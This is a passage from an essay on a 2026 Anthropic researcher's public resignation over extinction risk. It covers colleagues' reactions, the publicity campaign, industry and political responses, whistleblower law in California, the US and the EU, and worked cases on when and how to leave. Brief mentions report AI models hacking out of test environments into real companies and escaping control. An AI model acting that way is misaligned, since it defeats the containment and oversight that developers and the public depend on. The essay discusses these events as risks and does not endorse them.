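Evan Hubinger replied 83 minutes after Coxon's first post, judging by the two posts' ID numbers. He said that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and he put the chance of that above 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one.

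Samuel Marks followed about five hours later, speaking for himself and not for Anthropic. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction but keep building it under competitive pressure. He added that researchers had no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that can "nudge AIs towards ...", and mentioned the models that had hacked out of test environments and into real companies. Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "extreme caution" was now needed, and two of the company's safety staff said they too wanted companies to slow down.

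None of this had happened on such a scale after earlier resignations. A resigner's warning is usually weaker when colleagues stay and say nothing. In this case, the person responsible for alignment science, who had seen more of the evidence than Coxon, agreed with him. A company also can't easily dismiss a serving team leader as a disgruntled former employee.

Dario Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25% was already public, as were surveys in which the typical AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something about as bad. Hubinger's second statement, that the company has no plan that looks likely to work, had not been put to the public so plainly before. A layperson can understand this claim without having a view about probabilities, and Hubinger was in a position to know.

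The people who replied could presumably have written the same things at any time, but they did so when Coxon's resignation gave them an occasion. This is the best evidence that his resignation prompted something that wouldn't otherwise have happened that week. The replies also count against the idea that everyone who agrees with a resigner should leave too, since they would have carried less weight coming from three more former employees.

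On September 13 Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." paddo argues that Amodei risked nothing and changed nothing by saying so, because he accepted the diagnosis and then proposed to keep building. That is a little harsh, since a chief executive about to sell shares to the public takes some risk by agreeing that the company's product might kill people. But Amodei had said similar things for years without losing investors, and Coxon had predicted the reply when he said that Anthropic stayed in the race because it believed nobody else would act responsibly.

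### Arranged publicity and the appeal of fear

Coxon's posts had more than 100 million views by the next morning and over 115 million when Axios wrote about them. By September 13 the first post alone had 169 million, about 28 times as many as Leike's and well over a hundred times as many as Sharma's. (X counts a view each time the post appears on a screen, so the number of people is smaller.)

Some of this was planned. According to paddo, the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the first post, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. An exclusive takes days to prepare, so Coxon must have approached a journalist while he was still employed. On September 24 the outlet Pirate Wires cited unnamed sources who said that DEY., a public relations firm with many clients in AI safety, was booking Coxon's interviews (summary reposted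 in SmokingJoe, 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*). One of them said the firm had also booked Nate Soares, a well-known advocate of halting AI development, for interviews timed to coincide with the announcement. Coxon had insisted that he wasn't working with any outside organisation.

Talking to a newspaper in advance is ordinary, as companies do it with their own announcements, and it doesn't make a warning less true. Coxon's denial that he had a PR firm matters more. If it was false, he misled people while asking the public to trust his account of private conversations, which would make that account harder to trust. But the evidence that he had a firm comes from anonymous sources. Hubinger also said that Anthropic lacks a plan, and a publicist could not have made him say so.

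Someone who resigns with no journalist lined up shouldn't expect an audience like Coxon's, and people who conclude from his case that resigning works are partly crediting it with the effects of a good press campaign.

Other critics think the story spread because fear draws an audience. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, calls the extinction claim "absolutely preposterous" and asks why it keeps attracting people. Lichtenberg offers a more careful version, based on what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, then repeat it themselves, whatever the evidence. Someone who sees that thousands of others believe it may sensibly defer to them, without realising that most of them were deferring too. A small accident, such as which accounts shared a post first, can determine which of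 several similar warnings spreads.

As Lichtenberg says, a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the 169 million views are no evidence either way about whether Coxon is right. The sceptics' explanation is incomplete, because Leike and Sharma had frightening messages too, yet their posts spread much less widely.

Lichtenberg's proposed explanation is public anger about data centres, the buildings full of chips where companies train and run AI. He cites three opinion trackers that found majority opposition for the first time in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. Coxon's audience already disliked the industry, whereas Hinton's in 2023 did not. But Sharma's letter came out just as opinion was turning and still went almost unnoticed.

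Several other things had changed between February and September. Models had broken into real companies, Coxon's accusation was much clearer than Sharma's, the Journal had an article ready, and senior colleagues agreed with Coxon almost at once. paddo thinks the colleagues mattered most. Hubinger replied early enough to help, but the Journal's article came first. Nobody can tell from one case how much each of these contributed to the thread's spread.

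So much attention also distorted the message. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, Davila Montenegro (2026) worries about the effects of repeating Coxon's conditional warning as a date. Coxon's post described what AI developers believe *could* happen by 2030. A forecast that extinction *will* happen by then would also need separate arguments that dangerous models will exist, get past every safeguard and kill everyone in time. If people remember the claim as a deadline, they may take the arrival of 2031 as proof that Coxon was wrong, even if he described his colleagues' beliefs accurately.

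### What the summer had already set in motion

Coxon drew more attention to a movement he didn't start. By September 8, after the July break-ins and *Pacing the Frontier*, which he had signed, AI companies and governments were already talking about slowing down. Huamani quotes Anthropic's promise, made shortly before then, to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

Four days after Coxon's posts, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed his call to slow down. Most likely the essay was already under way, and the resignation affected when it came out and how many people read it. People often describe this as the industry's answer to Coxon, but paddo writes that the essay had a coordinated launch of its own, with four chief executives in one news cycle, and rival companies seldom agree in four days. The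 essay also opens with the break-in at Hugging Face and with AI improving itself, both of which had worried Amodei's staff since at least July.

The essay also does not adopt the temporary ban on improving models that Coxon had suggested. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Anthropic would choose its own speed and invite outside evaluators to watch.

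In Congress, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator on the left, promised a bill to pause AI development, though he was already drafting it before Coxon posted anything. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of models that could get out of control. Politicians with such different views rarely all respond to an engineer, and no earlier resignation from an AI company had produced anything similar, although a remark to a journalist commits a politician to very little.

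The most direct political result is modest. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, asked Coxon to testify on October 5, alongside representatives of large AI companies, as the council considered a package of AI bills. Such a hearing lets legislators question both a former insider and his old industry, but a city council has little power over training runs.

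Polls can't show how Coxon affected public opinion. The trend in surveys of hostility to data centres began months before he resigned, and many respondents are worried about their electricity bills. Most AI researchers in the November survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but a single survey can't show whether opinion had changed since August.

Further departures would be better evidence that he influenced his colleagues, especially if those who left named him as their reason. His best-known supporters, Hubinger, Marks and Benton, endorsed his account but stayed at Anthropic. Some engineers may have left or turned down offers because of him, but people who do that seldom announce why.

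In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. He still opposed a general pause. According to Axios' December report *AI leaders beg*, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture" (rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain). The waiting period is closer to Coxon's request than anything in the September essay. We can't know whether Amodei would have proposed it anyway, since his staff had been asking for something similar since July.

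Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing new models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and *The Epoch Brief* of November 11 put it at 174 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, five points above the previous record. That record had been rising by about 14 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra followed about a week later and roughly matched it. Both companies had probably done much of the work on these models before September, so the releases are weak evidence about how a resignation can affect training that hasn't started. But both companies made their release decisions after the talk of slowing down, and neither held its model back for long.

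On this measure, even a small slowdown would make a resignation worthwhile. In the invented figures used earlier, an engineer's whole contribution to the field brings superintelligence forward by about 42 minutes, and Coxon had already done three years of the work. If his publicity had a 5% chance of causing a one-month delay, the expected delay would be a day and a half, or about 50 times as long. Critics are right that the loss of one engineer's labour makes no difference to the race, but the publicity from his resignation may make one.

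The same calculation applies to possible harm. Suppose there was also a 5% chance that the resignation would set back safety work by a month, perhaps because the story about the publicists discredited later warnings, or because careless people replaced the careful ones who left. That could cancel much of the benefit, though nobody knows either probability.

Local opposition to data centres may have done more to slow AI in early 2026 than all the public resignations put together. Lichtenberg cites a count of at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, that it blocked or delayed in the first three months of the year, though some of those will have moved elsewhere. Neighbours worried about their electricity bills may have had more effect than the researchers who resigned because they could vote out the officials who grant planning permission.

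### Specific complaints and general warnings

Side by side, the cases look like this:

| Case | Attention | New information | Company conduct | Law | Pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hinton, Google, 2023 | Worldwide press | His changed forecast, but nothing about Google | No visible change | None traceable | No slowdown |
| Leike, OpenAI, 2024 | 6.1 million views | Safety was losing out to products | OpenAI broke up his team | None traceable | No slowdown |
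| Kokotajlo, OpenAI, 2024 | Wide press coverage | Helped expose the exit agreements | OpenAI dropped the threat to shares | Campaigned for whistleblower protection, which California later passed in part | No slowdown |
| Adler, OpenAI, announced 2025 | Press coverage | Little beyond his own fear | No visible change | None traceable | OpenAI sped up because of DeepSeek |
| Sharma, Anthropic, 2026 | About 1 million views | Almost none | No visible change | None traceable | No slowdown |
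| Hitzig, OpenAI, 2026 | A New York Times essay | A specific argument about advertising | No visible change | None traceable | Not her subject |
| Coxon, both companies, 2026 | 169 million views in five days | Senior staff confirmed their fear and the lack of a plan | Public agreement, then proposals already partly in motion | Invitation to a city hearing; a Senate bill already in draft | Stronger models in November |

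The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements supports the view that people who resign should make specific complaints. Kokotajlo objected to a contract clause that anyone could read and almost nobody would defend, and OpenAI could delete it without giving up much. Leike's complaint about the company's priorities was just as serious, but OpenAI could answer it by saying that it cared about safety too.

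Hitzig's complaint about advertising was also specific, but there is no sign that OpenAI gave way. Advertising, unlike the exit agreements, brings in money. So a precise complaint seems to help most when the company can fix the problem cheaply, and the problems that make people fear extinction are seldom cheap to fix. The change Coxon wanted would cost the companies more than any other on the list.

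His case also shows that a general warning can attract far more attention than a precise one. General warnings differ, though, in whether anyone can check them. Sharma wrote about the state of the world, and no reader could confirm or deny what he said. Coxon produced no secret document and described no broken rule, but he claimed that his colleagues privately feared their own work might kill everyone. People with the relevant knowledge could check that claim, and within hours some of his colleagues had said publicly that it was true.

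He might have achieved more with evidence that Anthropic had skipped a particular test, but he said he had none because he hadn't seen the company compromise on safety. A scandal would make a legislator's job easier, but an engineer in his position can't honestly invent one. An engineer who is frightened by a race in which every company follows its own rules can describe the race and say what she thinks should stop it, but she then depends on people with more power than a former employee to act.

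## Choosing whether to leave, and leaving in public

A researcher who thinks her work is wrong tends to start by asking whether to resign, but that is nearly the last thing she needs to decide. The order matters because some steps close off others. If she resigns and only then takes evidence to a regulator, she may learn that the law protected her only while she was an employee. If she signs her exit papers and then calls a lawyer, the lawyer may not be able to do much. A sensible order is:

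1. Does she object to the whole project, or to one practice?
2. Does her own job fall under the objection?
3. Does she have specific evidence that an authority should see before anyone else does?
4. What would staying achieve, and by what date?
5. If she leaves, is it better to go quietly or publicly?

### Working through the questions

A researcher can work out whether she objects to a practice or to the whole project by imagining that the company agrees to everything she might reasonably ask for, such as sound containment, honest safety reports and an outside reviewer with the power to stop a training run. If she would then be happy to keep building frontier models, she objects to a practice, and she should ask for the change or refuse the particular task before she considers leaving. If she would still believe that no private company may impose this risk, she objects to the project.

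The researcher should judge whether the objection applies to her job by the work she did last month, because job titles are unreliable. An "alignment" researcher who spent the month making a coding agent finish more tasks was doing capabilities work.

Evidence here means something a stranger could check, such as a dated test result that contradicts a published report. A strong feeling that managers aren't taking safety seriously doesn't count, even if it is correct. Anyone who has evidence should report it before going public, because publicity alerts the company and may leave them without legal protection.

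A reason for staying should be testable, like "By the end of March an outside evaluator will be able to delay a run", rather than one nobody could ever show to be false, like "I'm a good influence on the culture". Some people stay so that they can raise the alarm in an emergency. Critics of the companies doubt this plan. The most alarming information will probably go only to senior staff, and an employee who raises the alarm is likely to lose access, which would leave her only one attempt. There may also never be a single moment that looks like an emergency to outsiders. Someone who is staying for this reason should write down now what kind of event would make her act.

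Leaving quietly suits a researcher who has nothing to add to what the public already knows, or whose next job depends on the companies' cooperation, as an outside evaluator's often does. It is also better while an authority is examining her evidence. Leaving publicly makes more sense if she can describe something from her own experience, colleagues are likely to confirm it, and someone with power is about to make a relevant decision.

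### When leaving is a duty

A consequentialist has to work through all five questions, but a deontologist may need only the first two. If she accepts the objection about consent and her job is part of building the models, she has to stop doing that work, even if a colleague takes over her code the same afternoon and nobody notices she has gone.

Her duty is to stop doing the work, and resigning is only one way to stop. She could also transfer to a job that her objection doesn't cover, or openly refuse the work if the company kept her on. Resigning becomes a duty when there is no such job, or when she thinks that holding any job at the company supports the wrongful work. She can decline today to work on the next training run and remain an employee while a lawyer prepares her report.

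This duty doesn't require her to say anything in public. A duty to speak would need another basis, such as her knowing something that would help people in danger protect themselves.

Many deontologists will allow an exception if staying would prevent a catastrophe. That exception needs good evidence about what this particular person would prevent, and it is hard to imagine what that evidence would be for a pretraining engineer. If she objects to only one practice, the duty covers only that practice.

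### Whom the law protects

The United States has no single whistleblower law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that the federal statute protecting warnings about a "substantial and specific" danger covers only government employees. Most state laws protect only people who report lawbreaking. In June 2024, thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this gap in an open letter, because the risks they feared weren't illegal.

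California filled part of the gap in September 2025 with SB 53 (text in the AI law database AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The law applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It protects a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An evaluator of dangerous capabilities almost certainly qualifies, but a pretraining engineer probably doesn't. The definition doesn't mention contractors or former employees.

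A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law's safety rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The safety rules require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and tell the truth about it. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight.

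A frightened engineer is more likely to be excluded because her fear is too general than because of the 50-person threshold, which human extinction would far exceed. "The race will probably end in disaster" describes the industry rather than a danger at one company, such as "this model got out of its test environment on Tuesday and the fix doesn't work." SB 53 also requires her to tell someone on a list that doesn't include journalists or the public: the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above her, or another covered employee with power to investigate or correct the problem.

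Employees outside the definition keep their rights under section 1102.5 of California's labour code, the state's general whistleblower law. A pretraining engineer who discovers that her company lied in a safety report can rely on it when she reports the lie, but she probably has no protection if she reports a danger that breaks no law.

Retaliation is hard to prove. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies, and outsiders can't tell who is right. SB 53 makes such cases easier for employees to win. An employee must show that her report probably contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard, that it would have done the same anyway.

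SB 53 stands for now, but it doesn't apply where federal law overrides it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the main federal attempts to override state AI laws so far are an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute. A pending House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would block some state rules for AI developers on transparency, audits and incident reports, but one of its sponsors now wants stricter state laws to survive.

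European law protects more people. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies the 2019 Whistleblowing Directive to anyone who reports a breach of the Act. Koivula and Koch, who work on AI policy and whistleblowing, note that the Directive covers contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers as well as employees. It also protects some public disclosures, for example when the public interest is urgent or the person risks retaliation. The Directive has explicitly covered the AI Act since August 2, 2026.

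On the same day, the EU's AI Office gained powers to demand documents, evaluate models and order changes. It can also fine a provider €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The Office has a confidential reporting tool. The Office should acknowledge a report within seven working days, say within fourteen whether it can handle the case, and within three months, or six in exceptional cases, report back on what it has done (eucrim, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*).

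An engineer in San Francisco can use the EU's AI whistleblower tool if her company sells its model in Europe, but the EU may not be able to stop an American employer from firing her. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* cites Koch's comparison with American regulators, who accept tips from abroad but have limited power to protect the people who send them.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), the federal bill that would help most, isn't law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on May 15, 2025, and it went to the Senate's health and labour committee. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress usually finishes in December. Anyone about to resign should have a lawyer check whether the final defence bill includes the amendment. If neither version passes before this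 Congress ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

The U.S. Senate text would protect employees and contractors, including former ones, who report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that could let somebody steal advanced AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. They could go to a regulator, the attorney general, any member of Congress or their own managers. Anyone who lost a job for reporting would get it back, along with double the lost pay.

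In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026), Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues support the bill but object to the words "failure to appropriately respond", which would require an employee to prove both that the danger was real and that the company handled it badly. The company could point to almost any response in its defence. They also want the bill to deal with equity and visas, and to protect people who go public after other channels fail. A rival House draft, the Great American AI Act, is narrower still because it would protect only reports of violations of federal law (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

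| | California SB 53 | EU AI Act with the Whistleblowing Directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status | In force | Covers AI Act breaches since August 2, 2026 | A bill |
| Pretraining engineer with a lawful but frightening project | Probably no protection | No protection without a suspected breach of EU law | Possible, if she can name a specific danger and a poor response to it |
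| Evaluator employed by the developer | Protected | Protected when reporting a breach | Protected |
| Evaluator employed by an outside group | Not mentioned | Likely, since contractors and suppliers count | Probably not |
| Statement to the press | Not protected | Sometimes | Not protected |

Saying "I resigned because building superintelligence is wrong" doesn't clearly count as a protected disclosure under any of the three. People can still say it if their contracts allow it, but they shouldn't expect whistleblower law to help if the company objects.

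### What a contract can and can't forbid

A confidentiality agreement can lawfully stop a researcher from revealing code, unreleased results, training methods or customers' data, but it doesn't normally stop her from giving her opinion of facts that are already public. Saying "I think this race could kill everyone", for example, discloses no confidential information. Reporting what executives say in private is riskier, and she should consult a lawyer before taking such a claim to a journalist.

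A non-disparagement agreement can forbid even true criticism. Companies usually ask for one when an employee leaves, in return for severance pay. Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign OpenAI's, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Someone who plans to speak publicly should refuse any clause that would prevent it, even if she loses the severance pay. She should also reread what she signed when she joined.

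Neither kind of agreement can lawfully block every report to the authorities. SB 53 forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making disclosures that it or section 1102.5 protects. Federal securities rules forbid companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which could matter if a company misleads investors about safety. Federal trade secret law also lets a person disclose a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or an official to report a suspected violation of law.

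People who have signed a broad agreement often don't know this, so even an unenforceable clause can keep them quiet. When Senators Coons and Grassley introduced their bill, they argued that severance and confidentiality agreements have a "chilling effect" even on disclosures to Congress (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). SB 53 requires companies to tell covered employees about their rights, and Luskin's *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025) counts this among the law's useful features.

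### Preparing a public exit

A forum post titled *Do you work at an AI lab?* urges readers to quit today and supplies a short resignation email. The email gives no reason for leaving and ends by assuring the manager of the writer's loyal friendship. The post also calls clauses requiring employees to repay a signing bonus "questionable", but relying on that claim without advice would be unwise. Someone who follows this plan withdraws her labour, but neither her employer nor anyone else learns why she left.

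A better plan is to start by consulting a lawyer who represents employees, ideally a month or more before the announcement. The researcher should pay for the advice herself and keep it off her work laptop. She should ask what her contracts forbid, which laws cover her, and whether she may keep any documents. She shouldn't copy anything until she has an answer, because a company that can accuse her of taking files will talk about that instead of her warning. The Government Accountability Project, The Signals Network and Psst.org are reasonable places to start. All three work with whistleblowers and signed a letter that appears in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

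Then she should work out how long she can live without a salary. If she spends $10,000 a month, might need nine months to find work and sets aside $30,000 for legal fees, she needs $120,000 outside the company's shares. If she has shares about to vest, waiting six weeks for them would make her more financially secure, but her warning would be a little less convincing because she would be giving up less. For most people the money is worth the wait, and they can say openly that they waited.

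A visa can matter more than money. A worker on an H-1B, the usual American visa for skilled staff, generally has at most 60 days after the job ends to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. The current federal bill wouldn't stop an employer from using immigration status as a threat, so Gitau and colleagues want to add a ban on such threats. A worker on this visa should have a new sponsor lined up before she announces anything, or be prepared to leave the country.

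The best time to leave is shortly before a decision her statement could affect, such as a vote on a bill or the approval of a training run. She should then offer the story to one journalist who knows the subject, and agree with them on what is on the record before she says anything of substance. If a publicist or campaign group is helping her, she should say so at the start, to avoid the accusation Coxon faced.

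Before she writes the statement, it helps to sort her claims by how she knows them:

| Basis | Example | How to put it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She saw it | The team shortened a test from four weeks to one | State it plainly, if her lawyer agrees that she may |
| Colleagues told her | Several of them expect a catastrophe | Say how many told her, and don't name them |
| She infers it | Managers will shorten the next test too | Give the reasons |
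| She fears it | A later model could escape control | Call it a fear, and say how likely she thinks it is |

The statement should also say what would have made her stay, because this gives the company and legislators something to act on. She should leave out anything that would help somebody steal or misuse a model, even if it would prove her point. It is best to leave out guesses about colleagues' motives too, since they are hard to prove and she may need those colleagues to confirm what she says.

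### How public exits go wrong

The most common mistake when resigning publicly is probably vagueness, as in Sharma's letter. Overstatement is also a mistake, because a person who worked on data pipelines for five months and claims to have seen the company's secret plans will lose her credibility as soon as somebody checks.

Some people resign after a single bad week, and others wait years for a perfect moment. Setting a date in advance makes both easier to avoid. A researcher can also prepare the announcement well but fail to plan for the following month, when hearings and interviews take up all her time and she has no income.

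Observers find it hardest to forgive a researcher who leaves one frontier company for reasons that apply equally to its rivals, and then joins one of them. Moving to a rival can be consistent if her complaint was specific to her former employer, but not if she said that nobody should be building these systems.

### Work after leaving

A researcher's next job may matter more than the announcement that she is leaving. Government AI institutes and the independent groups that Rogero recommends, such as METR, hire people who understand frontier training. Policy organisations need staff who can tell a legislator whether a proposed rule would be technically enforceable. Former employees of AI companies have founded several safety non-profits, partly because funders trust people with that background.

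These jobs pay far less, and some depend on the companies for access to models, so a public critic may run into difficulty with one or two of them. Universities and journalism depend less on that access. Leaving AI for medical software or teaching is also fine. A researcher whose only reason for leaving was that she believed she mustn't take part has done what she needed to do by leaving, and she has no duty to become a campaigner.

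Her duty of confidentiality continues after she leaves. She can use her general skills elsewhere, but she can't hand over her old employer's unpublished methods, even to a group that would use them for safety.

### A pretraining engineer

Suppose an engineer improves the data for each new model. She puts the chance of extinction at 10%, and she would object to the work no matter how well the company managed it. She doesn't know of any rules that have been broken.

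She objects to the project itself, and her job is central to it. If she believes in a moral constraint against imposing this risk, she has a duty to stop, and the only open question is whether a transfer would satisfy her. She could give herself three months to find work she thinks is right. If she judges by consequences, she should compare what she could do elsewhere with what the company would lose, allowing for whoever replaces her. If she treats the danger as serious, leaving is better on almost any estimate, because she believes staying does harm.

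She has no protected disclosure to make, so she would need a lawyer mainly to read her contracts. Whether she should leave publicly depends on what she can add. "I built these models, and this is why I stopped" is an honest statement that she can support, but by itself it will probably get little notice. It would be much more valuable if two or three senior colleagues who are staying would confirm it. If nobody would, she can reasonably leave quietly, take a job at an evaluation group, and speak later when a legislator needs a witness.

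### An alignment researcher

A different case is someone at the same company whose work really does make models safer. She objects to the race but thinks her own job is permissible, so no moral constraint determines whether she should leave, and she wants to know what would do the most good.

Suppose she would do 1 unit of good by staying, while a public exit has a 1% chance of bringing about something worth 150 units, such as an effective law, and otherwise achieves nothing. Leaving publicly is then worth 0.01 × 150 = 1.5 units, so she should leave. If the chance is 0.5%, leaving is worth 0.75 units, so she should stay. The two options are equally good when the chance is 1/150, or about 0.67%.

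Both numbers are invented, but 150 isn't absurd. The safety researcher in the earlier example saved 32,000 expected lives, so 150 units would be 4.8 million expected lives. A law that cut the chance of extinction by 0.06 percentage points would save that many.

The main difficulty is estimating the chance of success, because nobody can tell 1% from 0.5%. Seven well-known researchers have resigned publicly from AI companies since 2023, and development didn't visibly slow after any of the resignations. If each had an independent 1% chance of a large success, all seven would fail 93% of the time. At 0.5% each, they would all fail 97% of the time, so these failures are almost equally likely under either figure. A researcher has to judge by her own circumstances, such as how senior she is, whether she can say something new, and whether a bill is close to passing.

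Other factors can change the answer just as easily. If she would do 0.6 units of good in an outside research job, leaving is worth 1.35 units even at the lower chance, so she should leave. If she has no outside job, and a public exit at the higher chance also carries a 0.5% risk of doing 100 units of harm, perhaps by discrediting later warnings, that risk subtracts 0.5 units. Leaving is then worth 1.0 units, the same as staying.

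A researcher can resign later but can't undo a resignation, so if resigning would be just as likely to succeed in a year, she does better to wait until then. Waiting is a mistake if public interest is fading or the most important decisions are about to be made.

When small changes in a guess keep reversing the answer, she can reasonably give more weight to what she knows well. She probably knows whether her research is making progress and whether the company uses it. If neither is true, staying isn't worth 1.0 unit, and even a small chance of success makes leaving better.

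### An evaluator with evidence of a concealed breach

The last researcher tests whether models would help someone make a biological weapon. In its published framework, her company promises not to release a model that could do this until its safeguards pass a test. She ran the test and the safeguards failed. The company released the model anyway, with a report stating that they had passed.

She objects to one practice and has evidence that an authority can check, so she shouldn't start with a resignation post. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so she has reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. She is a covered employee because her job is to assess such risks.

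She should see a lawyer that day, write a dated account from memory, and leave the files where they are unless the lawyer advises otherwise. She can then report to the attorney general without first complaining inside the company. Large developers must offer covered employees an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates on any investigation, but anonymity gives her little protection if only four people saw the result. If the model is on sale in Europe, she can also tell the AI Office. Since the model is already in public use, her lawyer should ask both for urgent action and consider also contacting a federal agency.

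She has good reasons to stay while the authorities investigate, because she can answer their questions and her protection as an employee is clearer than it would be after she left. If she works for an outside testing group, she is in a worse position, because SB 53 doesn't mention outside testers and the federal bill would probably leave them out. She would need to rely on European law, or on her own employer's willingness to make the report.

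The fine may not deter anyone, since SB 53 caps it at $1 million per violation and only the attorney general can sue. A forced correction would matter more, because customers and other governments rely on the company's reports. If nothing has happened by a date she agreed on with her lawyer, she can consider going to the press, though SB 53 doesn't protect that. California exempts her report from its public records law, and the yearly summaries that the attorney general must publish from January 2027 will leave out names. The company may therefore have to withdraw its false report without the public learning who she was.
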